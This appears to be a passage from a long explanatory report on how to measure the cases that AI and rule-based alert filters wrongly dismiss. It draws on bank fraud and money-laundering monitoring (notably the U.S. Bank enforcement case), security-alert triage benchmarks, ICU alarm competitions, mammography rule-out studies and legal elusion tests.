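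In the same test, the method caught all 81 known fraudsters who showed the warning sign it looks for, a detection rate of 100%. But it missed the 64 who didn't show that sign, so its detection rate among all of the known fraudsters, about 145 people, was only 55.86%. Neither rate counts fraudsters whom nobody had yet identified.

An AI can also mistake past decisions for the truth. In one task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated company data, the agent had to find thieves among 308 delivery couriers who had received a warning but kept their accounts. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, built a scoring model from how the company had treated earlier couriers. Given one courier whom the company had treated as a thief and one whom it had not, the scoring model ranked the first higher about 93% of the time. But that history was reliable in only one direction, so the 93% figure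 doesn't show how many thieves the agent would find. The prompt had recommended using the history, so the mistake was not entirely the agent's.

### How much evidence a bank needs before it stops looking

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks when a bank has enough evidence to let software approve payments that no analyst reviews. Deng proves that past data alone is never enough. Today's payments have no labels yet, and the records from previous months would look the same whether today's payments were all honest or all fraudulent. So the bank also has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change.

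In Deng's method, the bank audits a random sample of payments, including some that the software would approve, and waits for the outcomes. It allows automatic approval only if

cautious estimate of the past fraud rate + (assumed daily change × average age of the evidence) ≤ the bank's limit

Suppose the bank accepts fraud in at most 0.1% of automatically approved payments and assumes that the rate could rise by 0.001 percentage points a day. If the labels are on average 30 days old, the rate could have risen by 0.03 points since then, so the audits must show a past rate of at most 0.07%. If the labels are 100 days old, the possible rise equals the entire 0.1% limit, and no audit result is good enough. An organization that gets its labels late therefore has to assume that criminals change their methods slowly, or keep people reviewing the cases.

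Deng simulated such audits on three public datasets under the most favorable assumption, that fraud doesn't change. The last column is the total workload minus the cases that analysts would have decided anyway.

| Dataset | Decided automatically | Total review workload | Reviews that were only audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 84.4% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| ULB-Worldline | 67.4% | 46.0% | 13.4% |
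| Elliptic++ | 81.3% | 43.1% | 24.4% |

In the Elliptic++ cryptocurrency data, more than half of the reviews were audits of decisions the software had already made. A bank that advertised 81% automation could therefore save much less than 81% of the work. If it audited less, it would have to wait longer before automating anything.

Because almost nobody complains about money laundering, such audits are one of the few ways to find out what a system misses. One large American bank ran a limited version for years and then stopped.

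### The U.S. Bank case

U.S. Bank limited its alerts to match the size of its staff. The case did not involve AI, but it is unusually well documented because the bank's parent company agreed to a detailed *Statement of Facts* by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

In 2004, the bank began using commercial software that scored every transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. The bank set the software to raise a fixed number of alerts each month, rather than one for every transaction above a certain score. That number fell from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. The bank also ran 22 separate detection rules and capped the alerts from the six that usually produced the most.

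For much of this time the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. In June 2013, its monitoring of wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps more than once, and fewer than 100 of them received an investigative review.

*Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), by FinCEN, the US Treasury agency that collects suspicious activity reports, describes another limit. Once an account triggered an alert, the rules raised no new alert on it for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became and even if the earlier alert had led to a report. A 2013 review of just three rules concluded that the pause had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

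The bank knew from below-threshold testing that its limits caused it to miss suspicious activity. In these tests, investigators reviewed a small sample of cases that had narrowly failed to trigger an alert. By October 2009, they had tested 47 such cases, and 17 had led to reports. In a memo asking for more staff, the officer in charge of money-laundering controls gave the rate as 26%, although 17 out of 47 is 36%. He described the existing staff as "stretched dangerously thin".

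Later results were worse. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported rates of 30% to 80% for the four rules tested over the previous year, and FinCEN puts the average at 50%. Over the whole period, the bank should have filed reports on more than 25% and as many as 80% of the tested transactions, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*.

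Staff wanted to lower the limits but had too few investigators for the extra alerts. In April 2012, the bank stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the limit anyway. The employee who had suggested this reason admitted that it came from a small sample in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed the limit. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to deal with.

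A new officer ordered an end to the fixed quota of general alerts. In February 2013, the bank replaced the quota with a fixed score threshold, but set it so that the software would still raise about 500 alerts a month, and investigators saw no more than before.

The banking regulator began to uncover the limits in 2014. The bank later reanalyzed transactions from the six months before it fixed its monitoring. The reanalysis produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports, covering about $719 million. In February 2018, the parent company agreed to pay $528 million, and the bank agreed to pay FinCEN another $70 million.

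FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the 2,121 late reports, covering more than $318 million, to suppressed alerts. The bank's monitoring also had other gaps, including a failure to monitor Western Union transfers by people who were not its customers.

### Why a sample near the limit does not give the miss rate

An 80% result in below-threshold testing means that 80% of the tested cases deserved a report, not that the bank missed 80% of money laundering. The tested cases were among the most suspicious that nobody was reviewing. In the later reanalysis, only about 9% of the additional alerts led to reports. The two figures cover different rules and periods, but suspicious activity should become less common further below the threshold.

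Suppose a bank scores 10,500 cases a month and has time to review the top 500:

| Cases | Number | Share worth reporting | Worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the limit, reviewed | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| Just below the limit | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| Further below | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |

In a test of cases just below the limit, 40% are worth reporting. If the bank applied that rate to all 10,000 unreviewed cases, it would conclude that it had missed 4,000, or 93% of all the cases worth reporting. It actually missed 295 out of 595, or about 50%.

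The test can also understate the problem. U.S. Bank's software did not score the unmonitored Western Union transfers, so none of them could fall just below a limit. If the bank in the example had another 300 cases in unscored transfers, it would have missed 66% of all cases, but the test result would still be 40%.

Below-threshold testing is better suited to deciding whether to lower the threshold. If 40% of the next 500 cases below it deserve a report, the bank should probably review them. However, in its 2024 *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, argues that lowering a threshold by, say, 10% is unlikely to improve detection much. It suggests using the cases below the threshold to try out entirely new models.

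U.S. Bank is a counterexample to the group's argument, since the cases it tested in 2009 were all less than 10% beyond its limit. The bank had based that limit on staffing, so plenty of suspicious activity lay just outside it. The argument is stronger for a bank that bases its limit on risk, because the cases such a bank misses are more likely to be ones its rules aren't designed to detect.

A random sample includes cases far from the limit as well as those near it. The Dutch Banking Association says random sampling is often impractical for a model that scores all customers, because so few of them are suspicious that a bank would need an enormous sample. Sampling should be easier when an AI closes existing alerts, since a detection rule has already picked out those cases. In either kind of sample, analysts often take shortcuts, such as not contacting the customer, so they may miss laundering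 that a full investigation would find.

### Estimating missed laundering with a model

Another approach is to train a model on past alerts and use it to estimate how many unreviewed transactions are suspicious. *Laundromats* (van de Pol, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether this could help Dutch banks measure the false-negative rate of their monitoring rules.

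Banks don't know which of their transactions are laundering, so van de Pol used two artificial datasets of 180 million transactions each, one with more laundering than the other. Van de Pol learned about the indicators and thresholds in banks' existing rules from a literature review and seven interviews with specialists, then trained eight types of model on the transactions that had triggered alerts.

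The models' estimates of how much laundering the rules missed were far too low. The rules missed between 72.9% and 98.8% of it, but the models' estimates ranged from 15.6% to 64.9%. For every 100 cases that the rules caught, the estimates imply between 18 and 185 missed cases, while the true number was between 269 and more than 8,000. Results were especially poor when laundering was rare and when each bank used only its own data.

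This likely happened because the models were trained only on laundering that crossed a rule's threshold, so they learned to detect similar cases. A bank that relied on such an estimate could conclude that its rules catch most laundering when they miss nearly all of it. The true rates in the thesis come from the artificial data and don't measure how much laundering real Dutch banks miss.

### What banks and regulators expect when AI closes alerts

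The Dutch Banking Association accepts that a model closing alerts will miss some suspicious activity. It expects each bank to decide in advance how much missed activity it will tolerate, and to show that the remaining alerts still cover the risks the bank has identified. Staff should check a random sample of closed alerts, watch for declining performance, and retrain the model when behavior changes. They should also sort missed cases by type of laundering, because a model with good overall results may miss most cases of one type.

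The white paper also lists investigators' capacity as a factor in setting a cutoff, and suggests that adjusting the cutoff to available resources can help in some contexts. Banks are still meant to weigh capacity against risk and regulation, but the U.S. Bank case shows what can happen when staffing determines the cutoff. A bank using an AI could repeat that mistake just by changing the cutoff value.

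Both banking associations reject the principle of "no SAR left behind", under which a new system must catch every case that led to a suspicious activity report (SAR) under the old one. The Wolfsberg Group argues that banks file more and more reports without providing proportionately more useful information, and that the authorities may be unable to analyze them all. This is a reasonable argument for dismissing more alerts, since missing a report that nobody would have used does little harm. A new system that finds 150 useful cases but misses 20 that the old one caught may well be better.

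Their position on testing is harder to accept. The Wolfsberg Group wants regulators to reject parallel processing, in which a bank runs the old and new systems side by side, and the Dutch paper says it should not be a default requirement. Running both systems is expensive, but a bank that skips it loses the easiest way to count the alerts that the AI wrongly dismisses.

The Wolfsberg Group recommends an easy way to find some of the missed cases later. Banks also file reports for reasons unrelated to automated monitoring, for example after a branch employee notices something odd. For each of these reports, a bank can check whether its software had failed to flag the same customer or had closed an alert on them. This finds only the cases that somebody happened to notice, so the count is a minimum.

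The Wolfsberg Group published *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* in August 2025. According to FIN.'s *Wolfsberg Group reports on suspicious activity monitoring*, the group wants firms to start from the results they hope for and the risk they accept, and to balance the risk of a faulty model against the risk of financial crime.

American regulators set out firmer duties in the U.S. Bank case. A bank must test its alert thresholds, document why they suit its risks, employ enough staff, and have someone independent check that the system detects suspicious activity. These duties seem to apply whether a rule or an AI filters the alerts.

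A formal check at U.S. Bank also provided little assurance. The employee who managed the monitoring software wrote its "validation" himself and asked a colleague to acknowledge reviewing it. He assured the colleague that he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he wanted to avoid hiring outside auditors, which he thought would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

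New European Union rules take effect in July 2027. According to the Dutch Banking Association, they will require meaningful human intervention in automated decisions such as refusing a customer or blocking a payment. The association's examples do not include closing an alert. The rules may therefore protect a customer whom an AI wrongly flags more clearly than they protect the public when an AI wrongly clears a launderer.

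### What "fewer false positives" leaves out

Banks and their suppliers often describe a new system's success as a reduction in false positives. As with security tools, this figure leaves out the real cases the system closed, and a bank could achieve the same reduction by closing alerts at random.

A rise in the share of alerts that are real is better evidence, because random closures wouldn't produce it. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, this share rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89% with the new system for finding money mules. That is a large improvement for the analysts, but the share doesn't account for mules the system failed to flag. If a bank with 300 alerts a month at 61% switched to a stricter system with 100 alerts at 89%, the number of mules it found each month would fall from 183 to 89.

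Research on card fraud has the same blind spot. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think the precision of alerts is probably the most meaningful measure, because investigators can check only a few. They also propose a version that adjusts for days with little fraud. If 50 cards are defrauded and investigators find 40 of them in 100 checks, the adjusted precision is 80% instead of 40%. But if 500 cards are defrauded and investigators find 90 in 100 checks, both versions give 90%, although 410 defrauded cards went unchecked. Precision is a fair measure of how well the company uses its investigators, but it gives little indication of how much fraud remains.

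A bank that claims fewer false positives should also report how many alerts the AI closed, how many of those alerts a person checked, how the bank chose which to check, and how many of the checked alerts should have led to a report. For card fraud, it should add how long it waited for customers to complain. For laundering, it should state whether a "missed case" means a confirmed crime or only an analyst's suspicion.

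Published figures on missed cases seem to be rare for AI that closes laundering alerts in working banks. Banks may be reluctant to publish them because details of what a system misses could help criminals avoid detection. The most detailed evidence from a real bank is still U.S. Bank's, which became public only through a criminal case.

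## Measures that hide missed cases and measures that show them

An AI that dismisses real cases can still score above 90% on several common measures. Direct-Prompt, one of the five ordinary methods in the ALERT-BENCH test of security agents, is a good example. It had the best F1 score of the five, 0.744. The rates that Tsegai and colleagues report for it imply these counts:

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
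|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 134 | 1 | 135 |
| Dismissed | 91 | 1,021 | 1,112 |
| Total | 225 | 1,022 | 1,247 |

Direct-Prompt missed 91 of 225 attack alerts, or 40.4%. Yet 92.6% of its decisions were correct, 91.8% of the alerts it dismissed were harmless, and it cut the number of alerts left for analysts by 89.2%. A supplier could truthfully advertise any of the last three figures without revealing the misses.

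### Accuracy and negative predictive value

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, rises when real cases are rare, and so does negative predictive value. In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of the alerts came from an attack, compared with about 0.01% in the large security operation mentioned earlier. Suppose Direct-Prompt had the same error rates there and received a million alerts, 100 of them real:

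| | Direct-Prompt | Closing every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts missed (of 100) | 40 | 100 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.996% | 99.990% |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.99% |

Closing every alert scores higher on accuracy than Direct-Prompt does. Accuracy counts every error equally, and Direct-Prompt would catch 60 attack alerts but also raise about 980 false alarms. The number of false alarms is a rough estimate, because Direct-Prompt raised only one in the test. Negative predictive value correctly ranks Direct-Prompt higher, but by only 0.006 percentage points.

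Dividing the false omission rate by the base rate is a simple way to make negative predictive value informative, because it compares a dismissed alert's chance of being real with an average alert's. The ratio is 1 if a system dismisses alerts at random and 0 if it never dismisses a real one. In ALERT-BENCH, the chance was 8.2% for dismissed alerts and 18.0% for all alerts, a ratio of 0.45. At the lower base rate, the figures would be about 0.004% and 0.01%, a ratio of 0.40.

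Any error rate with a very large denominator should likewise be compared with the share of events that are real. Ndichu and colleagues list DeepCASE, a system that cut analysts' workload by 90.53% and underestimated the risk less than 0.001% of the time. If that is a share of all events, and 0.01% of events are real, the system could be missing up to a tenth of the real ones.

### Agreement with analysts and workload reduction

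Agreement with analysts' past decisions has the same weakness as accuracy. If analysts escalated 100 of 10,000 alerts, an AI that closed every alert would agree with them 99% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The AI that closes every alert gets a kappa of zero. For comparison, *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that security engineers who labeled its test cases agreed on 94.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.87.

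Kappa doesn't show who was right when the AI and the analysts disagreed, and if both closed an alert about a real attack, that still counts as agreement.

Workload reduction, reported alone, doesn't show how many attack alerts a system missed. Chain-of-Verification, the worst of the five methods in ALERT-BENCH, shortened the queue by about as much as Direct-Prompt but missed 67 more attack alerts.

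### False-negative rate at a stated workload

The most useful measure is the false-negative rate together with the share of cases dismissed. Either number is easy to improve by worsening the other, so an evaluator should fix one and compare systems on the other. Ndichu and colleagues recommend reporting how much a filter shortens the queue at a fixed false-negative rate, testing on alerts that arrived after the training data, and reporting how performance changes over time. Training data from the same months as the test alerts may contain near-copies of them.

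The typical upper limit cited for the false-negative rate in working systems is 2%. Even at that rate, a team with 50 real alerts a week would miss about 52 a year. At $200,000 each, those would cost more than $10 million. A team should therefore convert the rate into a yearly number of missed cases before accepting it.

Outside a staged test, a team can only estimate the share of real cases a system misses, because nobody knows how many real cases there were. The share also depends on the mix of cases. A system tested mainly on noisy, obvious attacks will seem to miss a smaller share than it would in ordinary use.

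### Relative sensitivity

An evaluator who applies the old and new workflows to the same cases can avoid the unknown denominator:

relative sensitivity = real cases found with the AI ÷ real cases found without it

Each workflow's sensitivity has the same total number of real cases in its denominator, so that number cancels out. Fan and colleagues reanalyzed a Norwegian study of 122,969 mammograms in which Larsen and colleagues simulated removing the lowest-scoring examinations before any radiologist read them. Per 100,000 examinations, the results were:

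| Examinations removed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,200 | 610 | 100% |
| 30% | 2,600 | 600 | 98% |
| 50% | 2,100 | 580 | 95% |
| 70% | 1,200 | 530 | 87% |

The losses grow quickly. Removing the first 30% of examinations loses about 10 cancers, while going from 50% to 70% loses another 50.

Relative sensitivity measures what patients lose compared with current practice, which is usually what a hospital needs to know. It doesn't count cancers that both workflows miss, so a program that finds only half of all cancers can still have a relative sensitivity of 100%. In the Spanish AITIC trial, which applied both workflows to the same women, relative sensitivity was about 115%. A net gain can still hide cancers that current practice finds and the new workflow misses, so evaluators should report gains and losses separately.

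### Missed incidents

To count missed attacks as well as missed alerts, a security team can calculate

incident miss rate = incidents with every alert dismissed ÷ all real incidents

Suppose ten intruders set off 100 alerts. One intruder causes 91 of them, and the other nine cause one each. An AI that closes 45 of the 91 alerts and escalates everything else misses 45% of the alerts but none of the incidents. An AI that closes only the nine single alerts misses 90% of the incidents but only 9% of the alerts, so it looks five times as good as the first AI if only alerts are counted.

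Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring results by incident for systems that group alerts into incidents, but their main measures for filters count individual alerts. Filters need both kinds of measure, because they can remove an incident's only alert before any grouping happens.

Incident counts depend on somebody deciding which alerts belong together, and most tests contain too few incidents for a reliable rate. ALERT-BENCH's main sample contains only one. An incident also counts as fully caught even if it is escalated too late, so an evaluator should record how far each attack had progressed when its first alert reached a person.

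### Misses weighted by severity

Missed cases differ in how much harm they cause. An evaluator can give each real case a weight and calculate

weighted miss rate = total weight of missed cases ÷ total weight of all real cases

AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH (3.1%), including one of the two about an attacker gaining administrator rights. If those two alerts each have a weight of 100 and the other 223 each have a weight of 1, the missed alerts make up 106 of the total weight of 423, or 25%.

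The weighted rate is more informative but less stable. If AIDA had caught that one alert, its weighted miss rate would have been 1.4%. The weights also depend on judgment, and a supplier could choose them after seeing the results. It is safer to set them before the test and to publish the plain counts for each kind of case. In the Danish study of chest X-rays, the AI missed more critical findings than the radiologists' reports did, and this was visible only in the separate counts.

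### Added delay

For an AI that reorders a queue, the harm to a real case is

added delay = time until a person sees the case with the AI − time without it

The average wait over all real cases can hide the patients who wait longer because of the AI. In the earlier radiology example, the average wait for patients with the disease fell, but those the AI failed to flag waited longer. A hospital should therefore report the delay for missed cases separately, along with how many of them waited past a set deadline.

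Alerts that nobody ever opens cause a worse problem, because the average delay leaves them out. Suppose analysts used to open each of ten real alerts after four hours. With an AI, they open nine of them after one hour and never open the tenth. The average delay among opened alerts falls from four hours to one, even though the analysts missed an attack. An alert that nobody opens should count as missed.

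To measure added delay, a team also needs to know when a person would have seen the case without the AI. The team can estimate this by replaying the old queue in a simulation or by switching the AI on and off at random. Ndichu and colleagues recommend comparing ranking systems with a simple ordering by severity, and counting only as many alerts as analysts can handle in a day.

### Scores that count a miss more heavily

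Separate measures often disagree about which system is better, so researchers combine them into one score. The F-beta score is a general version of F1:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × caught ÷ [(1 + β²) × caught + β² × missed + false alarms]

In the Fβ score, a miss counts as much as β² false alarms. Setting β to 1 gives the F1 score, which treats the two errors equally, while setting it to 3 makes a miss count nine times as much as a false alarm.

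This weight reverses the result for Direct-Prompt. Its F1 score is 0.74, compared with 0.31 for escalating every alert. With β = 3, Direct-Prompt scores 0.62 and escalating every alert scores 0.69, so by this measure the agent is worse than no agent. AIDA scores 0.97, still clearly better than either.

The weight can also decide which language model a team should buy. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with several models on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack:

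| Model | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | F-beta, β = 1 | F-beta, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 0.931 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0 | 31 | 0.777 | 0.946 |

Gemma is the better choice if a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. Its 30 extra false alarms cost $600 at $20 per review, so most teams should prefer it even though its F1 score is much lower.

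Begimher and colleagues at Amazon Web Services use β = 3 in SIR-Bench, a set of 794 simulated cloud security cases, 475 of which represent real incidents. Their agent caught 97.1% of the real incidents, missing 14, and correctly rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. It scored 0.942, compared with an estimated 0.86 for human analysts, but the human estimate comes from general operational data, not from the same cases. The formula printed in the paper swaps two terms and would give the agent about 0.75, but the reported scores match the standard form.

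Ordinary F-beta uses precision, the share of escalated alerts that are real. Begimher and colleagues replace precision with the share of false alerts that the agent rejects, so their score doesn't depend on the base rate. This makes results from different test sets easier to compare, but the score no longer shows how many false alarms analysts would have to review for each real alert. If one alert in 10,000 were real, an agent that rejected 73.4% of false alerts would send analysts about 2,700 false alarms for every real one, and its score would still be 0.94.

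They weight wrong dismissals more heavily for two reasons. A missed attack does more damage than a false alarm, and they think a wrong dismissal more often comes from invented facts or shallow reasoning, while a wrong escalation usually comes from caution. The second reason matters to someone trying to improve the agent, but a buyer should base the weight on the costs of the two errors. A weight of nine is very low for a team whose missed attacks cost 10,000 times as much as a review.

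An agent can also reach the right verdict by guessing from the type of alert. SIR-Bench therefore measures how much relevant evidence the agent finds beyond what the alert contains. In the real cases, the agent found 41.9% of the evidence that the engineers expected from a thorough investigation. A correct verdict is less reassuring if the agent found little evidence to support it.

### A competition to silence false heart alarms

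Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, describe a public competition to build software that suppresses false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care. The organizers scored each program by

score = correct decisions ÷ (correct decisions + false alarms left on + 5 × real alarms suppressed)

They tested the programs on 500 alarms, 157 real and 343 false. Clifford, in *False alarm reduction in critical care*, gives the results of the leading teams, and the exact counts follow from the published rates and scores. The table shows how three teams would have scored if a suppressed real alarm had counted once, five times or 20 times:

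| Team | Real alarms suppressed | False alarms left on | Weight 1 | Weight 5 | Weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couto and colleagues | 18 | 30 | 90.4 | 79.0 | 53.7 |
| Plešinger and colleagues | 12 | 42 | 89.2 | 81.4 | 61.3 |
| Kalidas and Tamil | 10 | 61 | 85.8 | 79.4 | 62.2 |
| No suppression | 0 | 343 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 |

Each team wins at one of the three weights. Plešinger's team won the competition's real-time event and would have won at any weight between about 2 and 13. Above a weight of about 88, leaving every alarm on scores higher than all three programs.

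A hospital might well consider a missed cardiac arrest worse than 88 false alarms. But as Clifford points out, false alarms also slow staff down and can make them miss real alarms, so a missed arrest shouldn't be given unlimited weight. Publishing the counts lets each hospital apply its own weighting.

The score also treats every real alarm the same. Only six of the 157 real alarms were for ventricular flutter or fibrillation, in which the heart can stop pumping blood. A program that suppressed all six and no other real alarm would have missed 3.8% of real alarms, a lower rate than any leading team achieved in the real-time event.

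In a second event, the programs could also use the 30 seconds of data after each alarm. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the winner without the extra data suppressed 88% of false alarms and 8% of real ones, while the winner with it suppressed 80% of false alarms and 1% of real ones. Different teams won the two events, but the extra data also helped individual programs. The share of real alarms suppressed fell from 6% to 1% for Fallet and colleagues, who won the second event, and from 8% to 5% for Plešinger's program. However, a hospital that waited for the extra data would delay every real alarm by half a minute.

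A later competition in the same series, on heart murmurs, also used unequal weights. According to *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm*, a patient with a murmur counted five times as much as one without, and a patient whose recordings the expert could not judge counted three times as much. The threefold weight rewards a program for recognizing when it can't tell. An AI that dismisses alerts needs the same ability so that it can pass doubtful cases to a person.

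### Weighing lost cancers against needless recalls

When researchers simulate a rule-out device on archived scans, sensitivity can't rise and specificity can't fall, so these two measures are rarely enough to determine whether the device is an improvement.

Fan and colleagues considered using positive and negative predictive value instead. If both rise, the device is an improvement. But calculating negative predictive value requires knowing which of the women who were never recalled had cancer, and screening programs rarely have that information.

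They therefore propose a measure called expected utility, which puts lost cancers and avoided recalls on one scale. It depends on

relative utility = (value of finding a cancer − value of missing it) ÷ (value of clearing a healthy woman − value of recalling her)

A relative utility of 111 means that finding one more cancer is worth 111 needless recalls. To compare workflows, an evaluator needs only their detection and recall rates:

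utility score = detection rate − recall rate ÷ (1 + relative utility)

Researchers estimate relative utility from how radiologists behave. Radiologists could always find a few more cancers by recalling more women, and where they stop shows how many needless recalls they accept for one more cancer. The figure of 162 for American screening comes from this method. Fan and colleagues calculated 111 for European double reading.

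Applied to the Norwegian simulation, per 100,000 examinations, the European figure gives:

| Examinations removed | Cancers lost | Needless recalls avoided | Lost cancers, valued in needless recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 590 | 1,110 |
| 50% | 30 | 1,070 | 3,330 |
| 70% | 80 | 1,920 | 8,880 |

The device does more harm than good at every setting, though the top row is approximate because the published rates are rounded. Removing 70% of examinations would be an improvement only if finding one cancer were worth fewer than 24 needless recalls.

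This calculation leaves out the reading time saved, which is the main reason to use a rule-out device. At the 70% setting, the net loss equals about 7,000 needless recalls, or a tenth of a recall for each examination that nobody reads. The device is therefore worthwhile if having two radiologists read an examination costs more than a tenth as much as a needless recall. Raising the setting from 50% to 70% is harder to justify, because the net loss for each additional unread examination is almost a quarter of a recall.

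Even this method may be inconclusive when there are few cancers. In the earlier American study of 26,540 mammograms, using the AI to remove 19.3% of cases lost about one cancer and avoided about 180 needless recalls, which is slightly better than no device at a relative utility of 162. Removing 20% lost about two cancers and avoided about 210 recalls, which is worse than no device. Fan and colleagues estimated a 72% probability that the 19.3% setting was an improvement, which is too low for a firm conclusion.

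The relative utility is also uncertain. The estimate assumes that radiologists already make the best trade-off, but some may recall extra women for fear of a lawsuit. Fan and colleagues note that the estimate varies with the statistical model and may differ for some groups of patients, such as women at higher risk. An evaluator should therefore repeat the calculation with a much lower and a much higher value, and report whether the conclusion changes.

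### What to ask for

Before letting an AI dismiss cases, a buyer or evaluator could ask for these figures:

| Figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of cases and real cases, and who decided which were real | Rare cases inflate accuracy and negative predictive value, and analysts' old verdicts repeat their mistakes |
| False-negative rate and share of cases dismissed, at the same cutoff | Either figure alone can look perfect |
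| Number of dismissed cases checked, how the checker chose them, and the range of uncertainty | A small or selective sample can find no misses by luck |
| Real cases found only with the AI and only without it | A net gain can hide lost cases |
| Missed incidents as well as missed alerts | One noisy attack can dominate the alert count |
| Missed cases by type and severity, as plain counts | A low overall rate can hide the most dangerous misses |
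| Added delay for real cases, and the number nobody reached | Averages leave out cases that nobody opened |
| Assumed cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, with results for higher and lower values | The weight can decide which system wins |

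## Checking what was dismissed

A buyer can get most of these figures only if somebody investigates dismissed cases. Medical laboratories have done this with cervical smears for decades, and their experience shows that a check can easily miss the errors it is meant to find.

### Random samples

In the running example, a security team's AI closes 6,000 of the week's 10,000 alerts, including five of the 50 real ones. Suppose the team draws 300 of the closed alerts at random, and analysts investigate each as if it had just arrived. At $20 per review, the audit costs $6,000. Each of the five real alerts has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the audit has a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of finding none of them.

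To see how little a clean audit proves, let p be the share of closed alerts that are real. A random sample of n alerts then contains no real ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which gives the "rule of three". After a clean audit, with 95% confidence,

false omission rate ≤ 3 ÷ number of alerts checked

If an audit of 300 dismissed alerts finds no real ones, the upper limit on the share that were real is 1%. That is 60 of the 6,000 dismissed, more than all the real alerts that week. Analysts found 45 real alerts in the queue, so the audit is consistent with the AI having a sensitivity anywhere from 43% to 100%. Even an AI that closed 6,000 alerts at random, about 30 of them real, would pass this audit one time in five.

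Larger samples help slowly:

| Closed alerts checked | Cost | Chance of finding none of the five | Most misses that a clean audit leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $6,000 | 77% | 58 |
| 600 | $12,000 | 59% | 28 |
| 1,500 | $30,000 | 24% | 10 |
| 2,700 | $54,000 | 5% | 5 |

The figures in the last column are slightly lower than the rule of three gives, because the rule doesn't correct for samples that make up much of the pile.

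If a small sample contains no misses, the largest plausible number of misses among all closures is about 3 divided by the share checked, however many closures there are. Pooling weeks of checks therefore narrows the plausible range for the false-negative rate. If the team checks 300 closed alerts every week for a year, it reviews 15,600 of 312,000 closures, or 5%, at a cost of $312,000. Finding no misses would still leave up to 60 plausible, but that would be 60 out of the year's 2,600 real alerts rather than out of one week's 50. With 260 missed attacks in the year, the analysts would actually find about 13, which would put the false-negative rate between roughly 6% and 16%. But if the developers replace the AI in June, the pooled figure will combine results from two versions and describe neither.

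The team can also check some kinds of closed alert more heavily than others. Suppose that all five missed attacks are among the 1,000 closed alerts with the highest scores. If 250 of the 300 checks go to that group and 50 to the other 5,000 alerts, the chance of finding at least one attack rises from 23% to 76%. Turcotte and colleagues divide Sophos's sample equally among alert categories, which similarly increases the share of rare kinds of alert in the sample. But the team learns less about the other 5,000 alerts, because even if all 50 checks there find no attacks, up to 6% of the group, or 300 alerts, could still be missed attacks. The AI dismissed these alerts with the most confidence, so nobody would otherwise look for mistakes among them.

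### The same test in lawsuits

Lawyers call this kind of audit an elusion test. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, and companies use search terms or machine learning to set aside those that are probably irrelevant. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* defines the elusion rate as the fraction of relevant documents in a random sample from the discarded pile, so it estimates the false omission rate.

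One such test took place in a 2023 patent dispute between O2COOL and Deal Genius over a cooling fan worn around the neck. According to the decision on FindLaw, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had excluded and found two that it should have handed over. The elusion rate was 0.083%, by coincidence the same as the security team's false omission rate.

Two relevant documents in the sample imply about 490 in the whole pile, with a plausible range from 60 to 1,800. Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the company had already found. At the same elusion rate, it would have missed about 9% of all relevant documents if it had found 5,000, and about half if it had found 500.

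ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded pile can make recall look too high. It recommends also sampling the documents that people have read, whether they marked them relevant or irrelevant. According to Sidley, the pool to be sampled in the O2COOL case included documents that reviewers had read and rejected.

A security team should do the same with alerts its analysts close. If the analysts recognize 90% of the 45 real alerts in the queue, four or five of the roughly 3,960 alerts they close will be real. That is a false omission rate of 0.11%, a little worse than the AI's. Auditing only the AI's closures would miss nearly half of the week's undetected attacks and leave the team with no human error rate to compare with the AI's.

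An elusion test also needs to lead to action if it finds relevant documents. In the case that Hunton describes, the court found the test reasonable and proportional. Any relevant documents in the sample would go to the other side, which could then ask for further searches.

### Rereading cervical smears

In a Pap smear, a clinician collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory technician checks them on a slide under a microscope for signs of cancer or its early stages. Most slides are normal. If the technician wrongly reads a slide as negative, the woman is not checked again until her next test.

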